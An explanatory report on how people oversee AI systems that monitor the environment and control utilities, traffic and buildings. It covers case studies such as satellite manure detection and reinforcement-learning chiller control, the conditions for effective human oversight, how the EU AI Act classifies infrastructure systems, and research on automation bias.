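# Transparency and human oversight of AI that monitors the environment and runs utilities and cities

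## What these systems do and what overseeing them requires

Electricity companies, water utilities, building managers, city traffic departments and environmental agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for monitoring and optimisation. Monitoring systems turn satellite images or sensor readings into alerts, such as a probable methane leak or a freshly cleared patch of forest. Optimisation systems choose settings or plans, such as pump speeds or the timing of traffic lights, to minimise a stated quantity (usually energy, money or delay) within stated limits. Many of these systems learn from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote, which is a large part of why people worry about whether anyone can check them.

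Human oversight means people watching an AI system in use, with the power to question, correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, but adds that someone must assign the job deliberately and that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder. On that view, a person's presence alone is little evidence that oversight works. "Meaningful oversight" is a narrower term for oversight by someone who has the information, time, skill, authority and motive to catch and correct errors.

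### From a satellite image to a farm visit

In Wisconsin, large livestock farms generally may not spread liquid manure on their fields in February and March, when frozen ground lets it run off into streams and wells. The state regulator, the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, relies mostly on complaints, which reveal one or two winter violations in a typical year. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from early 2023 in which a model searched satellite images for manure spreading.

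The researchers trained an image-recognition model on images from earlier winters in which people had drawn boxes around suspected manure. At most twice a week, the model processed new images of the land around known large farms. It drew a box around each suspicious patch and gave it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers sent the department only those alerts that scored above 0.5 and lay on fields where a large farm had permission to spread at other times of year. Staff in the central office then checked each alert on screen, often beside a summer image of the same place, and discarded those that showed shrubs, buildings or roads. For the remaining alerts, regional specialists visited the field or contacted the farmer, and decided whether there was manure and, if so, whether anyone had broken the law.

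The trial started from 40,995 images and yielded 533 alerts. Specialists followed up 123 of these, confirmed manure at 64 and found 11 violations. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was 12 per cent for the model alone and 52 per cent after the desk screening. If only violations count as correct, the model's precision was about 2 per cent. Most of the confirmed manure came from farms too small for the rule to cover, or had reached the field before 1 February. The trial found several times the usual yearly number of violations, but department staff doubted that the tool was worth the effort in its existing form.

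People could intervene at many points: choosing the land to search, setting the 0.5 threshold, screening alerts at a desk, visiting the site, and making the legal judgment. No farm faced a penalty on the model's output alone. But the checks after the threshold covered only the alerts. Nobody visited fields where the model had found nothing, and Rothbacher and colleagues accept that they may have missed a good deal of spreading.

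The human screeners could be wrong too, and a parallel trial gives some indication of how often. The Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group, had fifteen citizen observers drive to the sites. Among the alerts that went to both organisations, the group visited 24 that the department did not follow up, and found manure at 8 of them. The sample is small, but it affects how to read the 12 per cent, because the study treated every screened-out alert as a false alarm. Ground truth, meaning what an inspection or direct measurement shows, was available only for sites that somebody had visited.

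Delay matters more for some alerts than for others, and a methane leak confirmed after a month may already have done most of its damage. The United Nations Environment Programme runs a service that warns companies and governments about large methane leaks. A model outlines possible gas plumes in satellite data, analysts confirm or delete them, and only confirmed plumes lead to a notification. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,024 scenes, 2,851 verified leaks and 834 notifications in the first eleven months. Without a model to sort the images, analysts may start their review very late. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) reports that under an earlier procedure more than a month sometimes passed before an analyst saw a scene, while automation allows near same-day detection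 of very large leaks.

### From a sensor reading to a cooling plant

Optimisation systems leave people much less time. A chiller plant makes the cold water that cools a large building, and its controls decide which machines run and how hard. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a method by which a program improves its choice of actions from the results of earlier ones. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested the controller on two real plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. The paper is a few years old, but it describes each step unusually fully.

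Every five minutes the controller reads 50 measurements, among them temperatures, water flows and which machines are on. It then generates about 100,000 candidate actions, each a combination of 12 settings, and all of them inside the ranges that the plant permits. For every candidate a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and 24 further quantities that have to stay within bounds. The networks differ slightly from one another, so the spread of their predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. A candidate survives only if, for each bounded quantity,

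μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ the spread, u the limit, and α a preset number that fixes how much caution uncertainty calls for. From the survivors the controller usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. Now and then it deliberately takes a less certain one, to collect data. The building management system, which is the plant's ordinary control software, runs its own safety checks and can alter the command before it reaches the equipment. The researchers had the networks retrain every day on the newest data. Energy use fell by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other, compared with Trane's rule-based controller.

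People can intervene mostly before and after the controller runs. Beforehand, engineers configure what it minimises, which settings it may change and which limits apply. Afterwards, anyone with access to the records can compare energy use and temperatures with those under the old rules. While the controller runs, staff can watch, and the building management system can switch back to its usual rules. Nobody approves the individual changes, and it is hard to see how anybody could, since the controller makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift, each covering 12 settings.

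The limits on settings hold because the controller never considers a setting outside its range. The limits on future readings, such as a water temperature half an hour from now, hold only if the networks predict correctly, and Luo and colleagues say they could not guarantee this. Human oversight is therefore most needed when the prediction is wrong, and in those cases the controller's own figures will look normal.

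### Who acts, and when

In an advisory system, the AI recommends or warns, and a person decides and acts. In closed-loop control, the system's output changes equipment settings without a person approving each action. The same technology can move from one to the other. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how Google began in 2016 with recommendations that data-centre staff vetted and carried out by hand. The staff found that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the savings were possible without it. The later version acts directly, but it discards actions in which it has low confidence, and every command is subject to two separate sets of limits. Staff can also leave AI mode at any time and return control to conventional rules. Those rules are an example of a fallback, which is the simpler control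 method or manual operation that takes over when the AI is off or has failed. An override is a human decision to reject or replace the system's output.

All of this information comes from the company, and outsiders have little to check it against. Luo and colleagues, many of them from the same company, describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Even so, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning until a public primary source establishes that it is, and classes the two chiller plants as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. A wider review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), also concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

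*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulation benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes handing over control in stages. The controller would first run in "shadow mode", in which it receives live data and computes decisions but the plant only logs them, so that staff can compare them with what the existing controls did. It would then get supervised command of some non-critical equipment.

Writers on the subject usually distinguish three roles for the human: approving each action, watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, or setting the goals and reviewing the results later. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) finds the whole range in plans for power grids, railways and air traffic. In one air-traffic design, the AI acts only with human consent. In a highly automated railway design, the system reschedules trains by itself, and supervisors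 adjust settings such as the delay threshold or the priority of certain trains.

Human approval of every action may not be the strongest of these forms of control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which small groups of experts had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Exam grading is very different from control-room work, and the study was more about people's experience than their accuracy. Still, if people have only 15 seconds to approve each action, their approval may add very little control.

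### Transparent to whom

Transparency is access to information about how a system works and why it gave an output. Three audiences need different information, so the term means little unless one specifies who has access.

The operator, the person on shift who supervises a grid, plant or network, needs to judge the system's present output before it is too late to change it. For a cooling controller, the operator would need to see the sensor readings it is using, the settings it is about to apply, which limit is close, how uncertain the prediction is, and whether the local software has altered the last command, but probably not the inner workings of the neural networks. How a system presents its advice also matters. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, point to GridOptions, an advisory system in the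 control room of a transmission system operator (the company that runs a high-voltage network). It displays evidence for and against several possible actions, whereas a more usual design offers a single recommendation to accept or reject.

Regulators mostly review a system's decisions later, and look at more than one case. Mussi and colleagues note that people outside the control room have to understand a model when they decide whether to allow its use and when they reconstruct an accident. For either purpose, a regulator needs the system's stated objective and limits, its error rates under different conditions, and logs of inputs, commands, alarms and overrides. If a controller retrains every day, the version that was running on the night of an accident will be gone the next day unless the utility keeps a copy. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework, separating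 real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over weeks and leads to retraining or redesign, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

Residents, journalists and researchers need to know that a system exists, what it is for, how often it is wrong and in which direction, and who is responsible for it, rather than operational details such as valve positions. The Wisconsin researchers published their code and all the alerts they sent, with the results of the field checks, so anyone can recompute the precision figures above. The United Nations methane programme has a public map of the leaks it detects. *Explainable Comparison of Feature-Based and Deep Learning Models for TROPOMI Methane Plume* (2026) describes another public map, the Methane Hotspot Explorer, which shows a plume only after two experts have independently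 checked it. These maps provide some transparency, but they cannot show the leaks that the systems missed, so readers have to look at test results for those. Růžička and colleagues report that, on 200 full satellite scenes, the type of model that the United Nations programme uses found 207 plumes, missed 104 and raised 1,501 false alarms.

Giving one audience access to information about a system does not inform the others. A utility can give its control room good displays while telling the regulator almost nothing, and a published dataset does not help someone with four minutes to act.

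### Four conditions, and a night shift

Laws increasingly require human oversight, the European Union's AI Act among them, and this has made it more pressing to say when oversight works. The account that later writers lean on most comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person would need in order to do that. Their answer has four parts:

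- *Causal power*: the person can really change the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which takes attention and a clear head.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

All four have to hold at once. For example, an operator is alone at three in the morning in the control room of a water utility, where a closed-loop controller runs the pumps to save electricity and keep the storage tanks above a minimum level. Under the job description, the operator is responsible for the network and may override the controller at any time. The level sensor in one tank has stuck at a high reading, and the tank is emptying.

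An operator lacks causal power over a pump if they can start it by hand but the controller recalculates every five minutes and turns it off again. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option because it looks like influence but makes no real difference. A button that returns the whole network to the fallback rules is better, if the operator presses it in time. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the tank will run dry in 40 minutes and a refill takes 30 minutes to help, the operator has 10 minutes to decide.

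The operator's harder problem here is knowing that something is wrong. The display shows a full tank because it uses the same stuck sensor as the controller. An explanation of the controller's reasoning would not help much, since that reasoning would be sound if the tank were full. The operator needs a second, independent source, perhaps the flow meters on the pipes out of the tank, and a reason to check it.

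Oversight also depends on the person doing it. Sterz and colleagues count both severe lack of sleep and work so uneventful that a normal mind wanders as failures of self-control, which places much of the blame on the design of the job rather than the operator's character. The work environment can also undermine an operator's intentions. If every override requires a written report, an operator who has only a vague suspicion may leave the controller alone because they can't justify overriding it. Sterz and colleagues offer this as a plausible hypothesis and do not claim to have measured it.

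So the operator has full formal authority all night, and the tank still runs dry. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, which implies that an operator who lacked them was not responsible for the failure, whatever the job description said. People in that position seem to feel something similar. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had one. This finding concerns how people see their role and doesn't show how well they perform it.

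The four conditions are conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that nobody can tell from the definition alone whether a given control room meets the conditions. Somebody has to find out what the people in it notice and do.

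A particular reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. It can affect skilled and conscientious people. Sterz and colleagues note that it becomes more likely when a system has been reliable for a long time, because it is then rational to pay attention to other tasks.

The evidence has to show whether the people who oversee these systems detect errors in time to correct them, and whether anyone outside the utility or agency can find out if they do. Job descriptions and laws can establish who is formally in charge, but it takes experiments, fault records or accident reports to show whether that person would have noticed a stuck sensor. Whether outsiders could check depends on what the organisation discloses.

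## What laws and official guidance require of utilities and agencies

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. These systems include some of the AI used in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules for infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027.

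Almost everything a utility will have to do depends on whether its system is classed as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems cover logs, instructions, displays, stop functions and staffing. Very few duties apply to other systems, even those people rely on every day.

### How an infrastructure system becomes high-risk

AI systems can fall into the class in two ways. The first is by being part of a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as a lift or medical device. Utilities will mostly encounter the second, which is by having a sensitive use listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list, on critical infrastructure, covers AI systems that act as safety components in running road traffic, essential digital services such as data centres, or the supply of electricity, gas, heat and water. The Act calls the company that develops and markets a system its provider, and the utility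 or city that uses the system its deployer.

A system that runs in a power station or a waterworks has to be a safety component to be covered, and the meaning of that term has changed. In the Act as adopted in 2024, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The legislators later decided that providers could not tell from this definition whether their products were covered. According to the preamble of the European Union's amending regulation, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. It does not have one if the provider intends it solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience.

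The failure test, which looks at what happens when a system fails, could reach much further. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a trade-press report written after the Omnibus took effect, treats the test as still valid and concludes that AI for load distribution, grid stability and switching is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is narrower for infrastructure. The Commission first asks whether the system itself directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and it excludes systems that merely inform, support or optimise.

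Until a court rules, a provider could defend more than one classification of the water utility's pump controller from the night-shift example. If the provider sells it as a way to save electricity, and a separate alarm monitors the tank level, it looks like an optimisation tool. If the provider also presents it as protection against tanks running dry, it begins to look like a safety component. It might qualify as a safety component under the failure test in either case, because an empty tank can leave a hospital without water.

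The provider's own description of an AI system matters a good deal, but providers can't avoid the law through wording alone. The European Commission determines the system's intended purpose from the instructions, sales material and technical documents taken together. Terms of service that forbid high-risk use do not help a company whose advertising encourages it.

Under the draft guidelines, the system is high-risk only if the utility or road authority using it is a "critical entity", meaning an organisation that its national government has designated under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that the same system is not high-risk when an organisation without that status uses it. A pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk in a large city but not in the next town.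 A designated utility does not have to tell its supplier about its status, and can ask for compliance in the tender without giving a reason.

Closed-loop control alone does not make a system high-risk. The chiller controllers that Luo and colleagues tested would probably not count as high-risk, both because their purpose was to save energy and because the heating category covers district heating and cooling, not the plant of a single building.

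### The duties on providers and utilities

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system becomes dangerous and let the utility monitor how it runs. Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to make the system clear enough for the utility to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and how to read the logs. Article 13 entitles the utility, but not residents, to this information.

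Article 14 concerns human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
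- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the utility to follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The utility must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

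These duties cover a fair part of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. Override and stop functions give operators causal power, and the provisions on understanding and interpretation address epistemic access. If the pump controller were classed as high-risk, its provider would need to offer a safe way to switch it off, and arguably a display on which an operator could notice a stuck level sensor. The utility would also have some responsibility for the sensor, since it supplies the input. But the Act sets no minimum time for a decision, no staffing level and no limit on alarms per hour, and it does not explicitly require anyone to test whether operators detect faults.

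Technical standards are supposed to supply some of that detail, and a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems.

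Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they point out that it only requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. The bias occurs at the utility, and its causes include motivation and the organisation of work, which a provider can hardly control. Article 26 obliges the utility to choose competent people but does not mention the bias. On a lenient reading, a provider could comply by putting a warning in the manual, and the utility could still have one tired person monitor the system all night.

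Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can enforce the rule. Proving that an overseer relied too much on a machine requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and in many fields, such as hiring, nobody knows. Infrastructure may be an easier case, because investigators can check outcomes such as whether a tank ran dry. Even then, nobody can tell from a log of the system's outputs whether the operator looked at anything else. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on the bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias as a risk in its own right. The European Parliament came closer to that approach in an earlier opinion, which warned that a human in the loop is not a workable corrective in every case and called for safety by design. The final Act's preamble does not repeat the warning.

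### The Commission's examples

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months late according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by November 2026, so the classifications below could still change.

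| What the system does | High-risk in the draft? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes | It limits physical harm to road users and vehicles |
| Recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quays | Yes | If it fails, a collapse could come without warning |
| Senses pressure in water-pressure monitoring | Yes | It is a safety component in drinking-water distribution |
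| Predicts sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component in drinking-water distribution |
| Detects grid anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It bears on critical functions |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing signals | No | It provides insights, and traffic can run without it |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Separate systems handle the core safety functions |
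| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several and takes no action itself |
| Detects grid anomalies for a person to check | No | It enriches the person's decision |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link to potential harm |

Most of the list follows from direct protection. A controller that gives a green light to two crossing streams of traffic can cause a collision within seconds. A poor demand forecast raises costs, but it can have a physical effect only after several more steps.

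Some of the reasoning is harder to follow. The Commission excludes traffic-flow analysis from the class partly because traffic can run without it. Yet it includes the bridge system, which it compares to an emergency button and describes as unnecessary for managing the bridge. Maintenance tools are similarly difficult. The draft lists detecting worn parts that would cause physical harm if nobody replaced them as a safety function, but it excludes both of its predictive-maintenance examples, one for roads and one for gas pipelines. The Commission explains that other safety measures remain in place, and it says elsewhere that assessors should take backup systems into account. This is sensible engineering, but it means that two utilities with identical software could be classified differently, depending on what else they have installed.

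The Commission lists grid anomaly detection as an example of both a high-risk system and one that is not high-risk. The high-risk version supports decisions about critical functions while the grid is running. The other version's output may be used, for example, to plan later improvements to the grid. That difference would be clear on its own, but the Commission adds that a human operator checks the anomalies and that the system exists to enrich that person's decisions, which is also a fair description of the high-risk version. A provider with one product could probably write an honest description of it that fits either entry.

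### Whether a human decision takes a system out of the class

According to the European Commission, whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on what it is for, and human involvement does not change that. A provider therefore cannot escape the duty to design for effective oversight by requiring someone to review the output or by leaving the final decision to a person. Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft the same way.

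Some systems that fall under Annex III are exempt, for example those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that its system qualifies. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than preparatory work.

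The definition of a safety component gives a provider more room to keep a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission requires direct protection and excludes systems that merely inform, so a system that advises a person will often not qualify. A product that changes the traffic lights is high-risk, but one that only analyses the same traffic is not. The Commission says that the outage-warning system does not act by itself and only adds to the options in the control centre. It also excludes the imbalance-forecasting system, which in its example works under a human's supervision, even though it accepts that a malfunction could mislead people inside and outside the company and affect grid stability.

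The worry is therefore partly justified. Adding a reviewer to a traffic-light controller does not change its classification, but a provider that designs its product as an advisory tool from the start may well keep it out of the high-risk class. This is not guaranteed, because the Commission includes in that class the bridge system, the sewage predictor and the high-risk version of anomaly detection, which presumably all work by warning somebody.

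The Commission justifies the exclusion by saying that an advisory system has no direct safety function. It notes that even if the outage-warning system wrongly predicts an outage, no outage results. This is true of false alarms, but it leaves out the case in which an outage is coming and the system gives no warning. Automation bias makes that case worse, because after two good years with a warning tool, an operator may have stopped checking the other screens and started to treat no warning as an all-clear, which the tool wasn't designed to give.

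The Commission could reply that the grid does not depend on the operator's attention alone. Other safety systems keep working, and if the tool fails to give a warning, the control room is no worse off than it was without the tool. There is also a practical argument for keeping the class narrow. If every warning tool carried the full set of duties, some utilities would go without one, and an imperfect warning is probably better for an operator than none.

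The Commission is right that a missed warning does little harm if people keep using their other sources of information after the tool arrives. But if they stop, the tool becomes part of the protection without anyone saying so. This is hard to address in law because the provider classifies the system before it goes on the market, and people form the habit of relying on it afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a design especially prone to automation bias is not a criterion for high-risk status. The Act addresses the bias only in systems that are high-risk for other reasons.

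The rules partly remedy this by giving the provider's duties to any organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A utility that removed its old alarms and told staff to rely on the warning tool might well take on those duties, but it probably would not if night-shift staff gradually came to rely on the tool without anyone deciding that they should.

For a tool outside the class, the Act gives the control room no right to logs, to instructions on accuracy, or to a trained overseer. The provider need not tell anyone how often the tool misses an outage. A general duty on AI literacy still applies, but the Omnibus has also softened that. The original Act required utilities and agencies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and they must now take measures to support that understanding. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission,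 in a review published on 22 May 2026, noted proposals to extend the infrastructure class to systems integral to reliability and continuity, but called any amendment premature for now.

### What the Act withholds from the public

Three provisions of the EU AI Act would give outsiders some information about high-risk systems, but in the text adopted in 2024 all three make an exception for critical infrastructure. Article 27 requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, unless the system falls under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. Article 49 requires most high-risk systems to be registered in an EU database, much of which the public can read, but infrastructure systems go in a national register instead. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions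 that significantly affect them, but not of decisions based on infrastructure systems.

Security is the likely reason for the exceptions, since a public list of the software that protects a country's water supply would interest attackers. A pump setting is not a decision about anybody in particular, but infrastructure systems do sometimes favour one group over another. The European Commission's examples include a traffic controller that gives certain road users priority. People who wait longer at its red lights have no right under the Act to learn why, and Article 27 does not require the city to find out who they are.

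Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the duties apply. A system's status depends on whether its user is a critical entity, and the Commission accepts that this can remain confidential. A system that fits a listed use but is exempt because it performs narrow or preparatory tasks must still be registered in the EU database, though the entry has been simplified since the Omnibus. The European Union calls such registration crucial for public accountability, but the requirement does not cover tools that never counted as safety components, such as the outage-warning system. Court rulings, procurement records and environmental information law can also give outsiders access to information.

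### Where environmental monitoring falls

Environmental monitoring is not among the eight areas of Annex III, and the European Commission treats the list of uses within those areas as exhaustive. Searching satellite images for manure, methane or cleared forest therefore does not make a system high-risk, even if an agency relies on it to decide where to send inspectors. Such a system is also unlikely to count as a safety component, because that definition concerns the protection of people and property. The Act requires serious harm to the environment to be reported, but only when a high-risk system causes it.

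The draft classifies a system that predicts sewage overflow as high-risk where the overflow affects drinking water. This example would not apply if the sewage only ran into a river, and the provider would have to argue from the general definition whether the system is high-risk. That question remains open because wastewater treatment belongs to the water category.

An agency's system might also fall within the class as a law enforcement system, for example if investigators used it to profile suspects or evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal case. The Wisconsin model examined fields, and specialists made the legal judgment after a visit, so a European equivalent would probably fall outside the class. A model that scored individual farmers on how likely they were to break the law would need closer examination, because the Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, which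 brings them within the uses that concern the evaluation of people.

Monitoring agencies therefore have almost no oversight duties under the Act. A European agency running a trial like the one in Wisconsin could decide for itself how much checking to do.

### Dates and older systems

The rules for infrastructure were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but have been delayed until December 2027. The European Union attributes the delay to missing standards and to national authorities that were not ready. Duball reports that more than 110 European businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the legislators did not tie the new date to the publication of standards, so the duties will start then even if the standards do not exist.

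Many systems will not have to meet these requirements for years. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Authorities are to judge this by type and model, which suggests that later copies of an unchanged product may also be exempt. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city's traffic department must therefore comply by then, but a private water company that installs a pressure monitor in November 2027 could run it unchanged indefinitely without complying.

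Other laws still apply in the meantime. Bayern Innovativ lists the EU's cybersecurity and resilience directives, energy law and technical safety requirements, which the Act supplements.

### Guidance in the United States and Britain

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Britain, Germany and other countries published principles for the secure use of AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask organisations to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. They want people to remain responsible for safety, and they warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. The principles are not binding on utilities, but a regulator or an insurer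 could use them as a measure of good practice.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is not binding. The mandatory rules on control rooms require certified system operators and oblige grid companies to act to keep the network reliable, whether the advice on the screen came from a person, a conventional program or a neural network.

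In 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, issued guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks energy companies to make accountability clear, assess risks in proportion to how they use AI, and have competent staff. The guidance creates no new obligations, but companies remain bound by their licences and existing law, and they can't excuse a breach by saying an AI system caused it.

The non-binding documents have one advantage over the AI Act in that they apply more broadly. CISA's principles cover a demand forecaster or an outage-warning tool in a control room even if no one has first determined that it is a safety component. A European grid company will find more advice in them on how its operators should use such a tool than in the Act's binding rules.

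## Why checking becomes harder as automation improves

The AI Act and the non-binding guidance both rely on a person who watches an automated system and steps in when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this job gets harder as the automation gets better. She had process plants and aircraft cockpits in mind, but her argument applies fairly well to AI because it is about the work that remains for people and depends little on what kind of machine does the rest.

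### What automation leaves for people

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also notice when the automation fails. But the operator no longer does the routine work that kept them in practice.

Operators lose manual skill when they stop using it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again, and will struggle to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own correction. Operators also lose knowledge of the plant, because people build that knowledge by applying it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She worried that the first automated plants relied on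 the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing from moment to moment. People who controlled plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has no such preparation and has to deal with something unusual. This takes more than average skill, and the operator probably has less than average.

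Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a water main starts to leak, a controller that holds the pressure steady will make the pumps work harder, and the pressure reading won't drop until the pumps reach their limit.

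Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that the person monitoring an automated system has "an impossible task". If a utility installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, then no operator can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why anyone should trust that judgment over the computer's.

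Better automation does not seem to make checking harder in every case, because checking a decision is sometimes much easier than making it. An operator who could never find the cheapest of 100,000 pump plans can still see that a tank is emptying, provided the level sensor works. Checking is more likely to become harder when errors look like ordinary decisions, such as a plan that is slightly too risky for tomorrow's weather.

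### Busy people and bored people

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments in which people had too much to do, unlike Bainbridge's monitor, who has too little. Complacency, in this literature, means that people monitor an automated task less well because they trust it. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

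Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. It affects teams as well as individuals, so a second person in the control room is not a complete safeguard. They explain both complacency and automation bias largely through attention. Giving less attention to a system that has caused no trouble is usually sensible, which is partly why the habit is so hard to train away.

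This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, because an operator may know about the bias and still be looking at another screen. The review is from 2010 and covers older decision aids, so experiments with control-room staff are needed to establish how strong the effect is with present systems.

### Rules that assume people can do it

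In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022), a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, took the argument from psychology to law by examining 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stressed that a person must keep discretion, and seven, including the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, required "meaningful" human involvement.

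None of those seven defined "meaningful", but Green found three requirements in them. The overseer must be able to disagree with the system, must understand it, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on its advice. He then compared each requirement with the experimental evidence. People who are allowed to disagree with a system tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations often fail to help, and sometimes make people trust bad advice more. People also keep relying on the system when they are explicitly told to verify it. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

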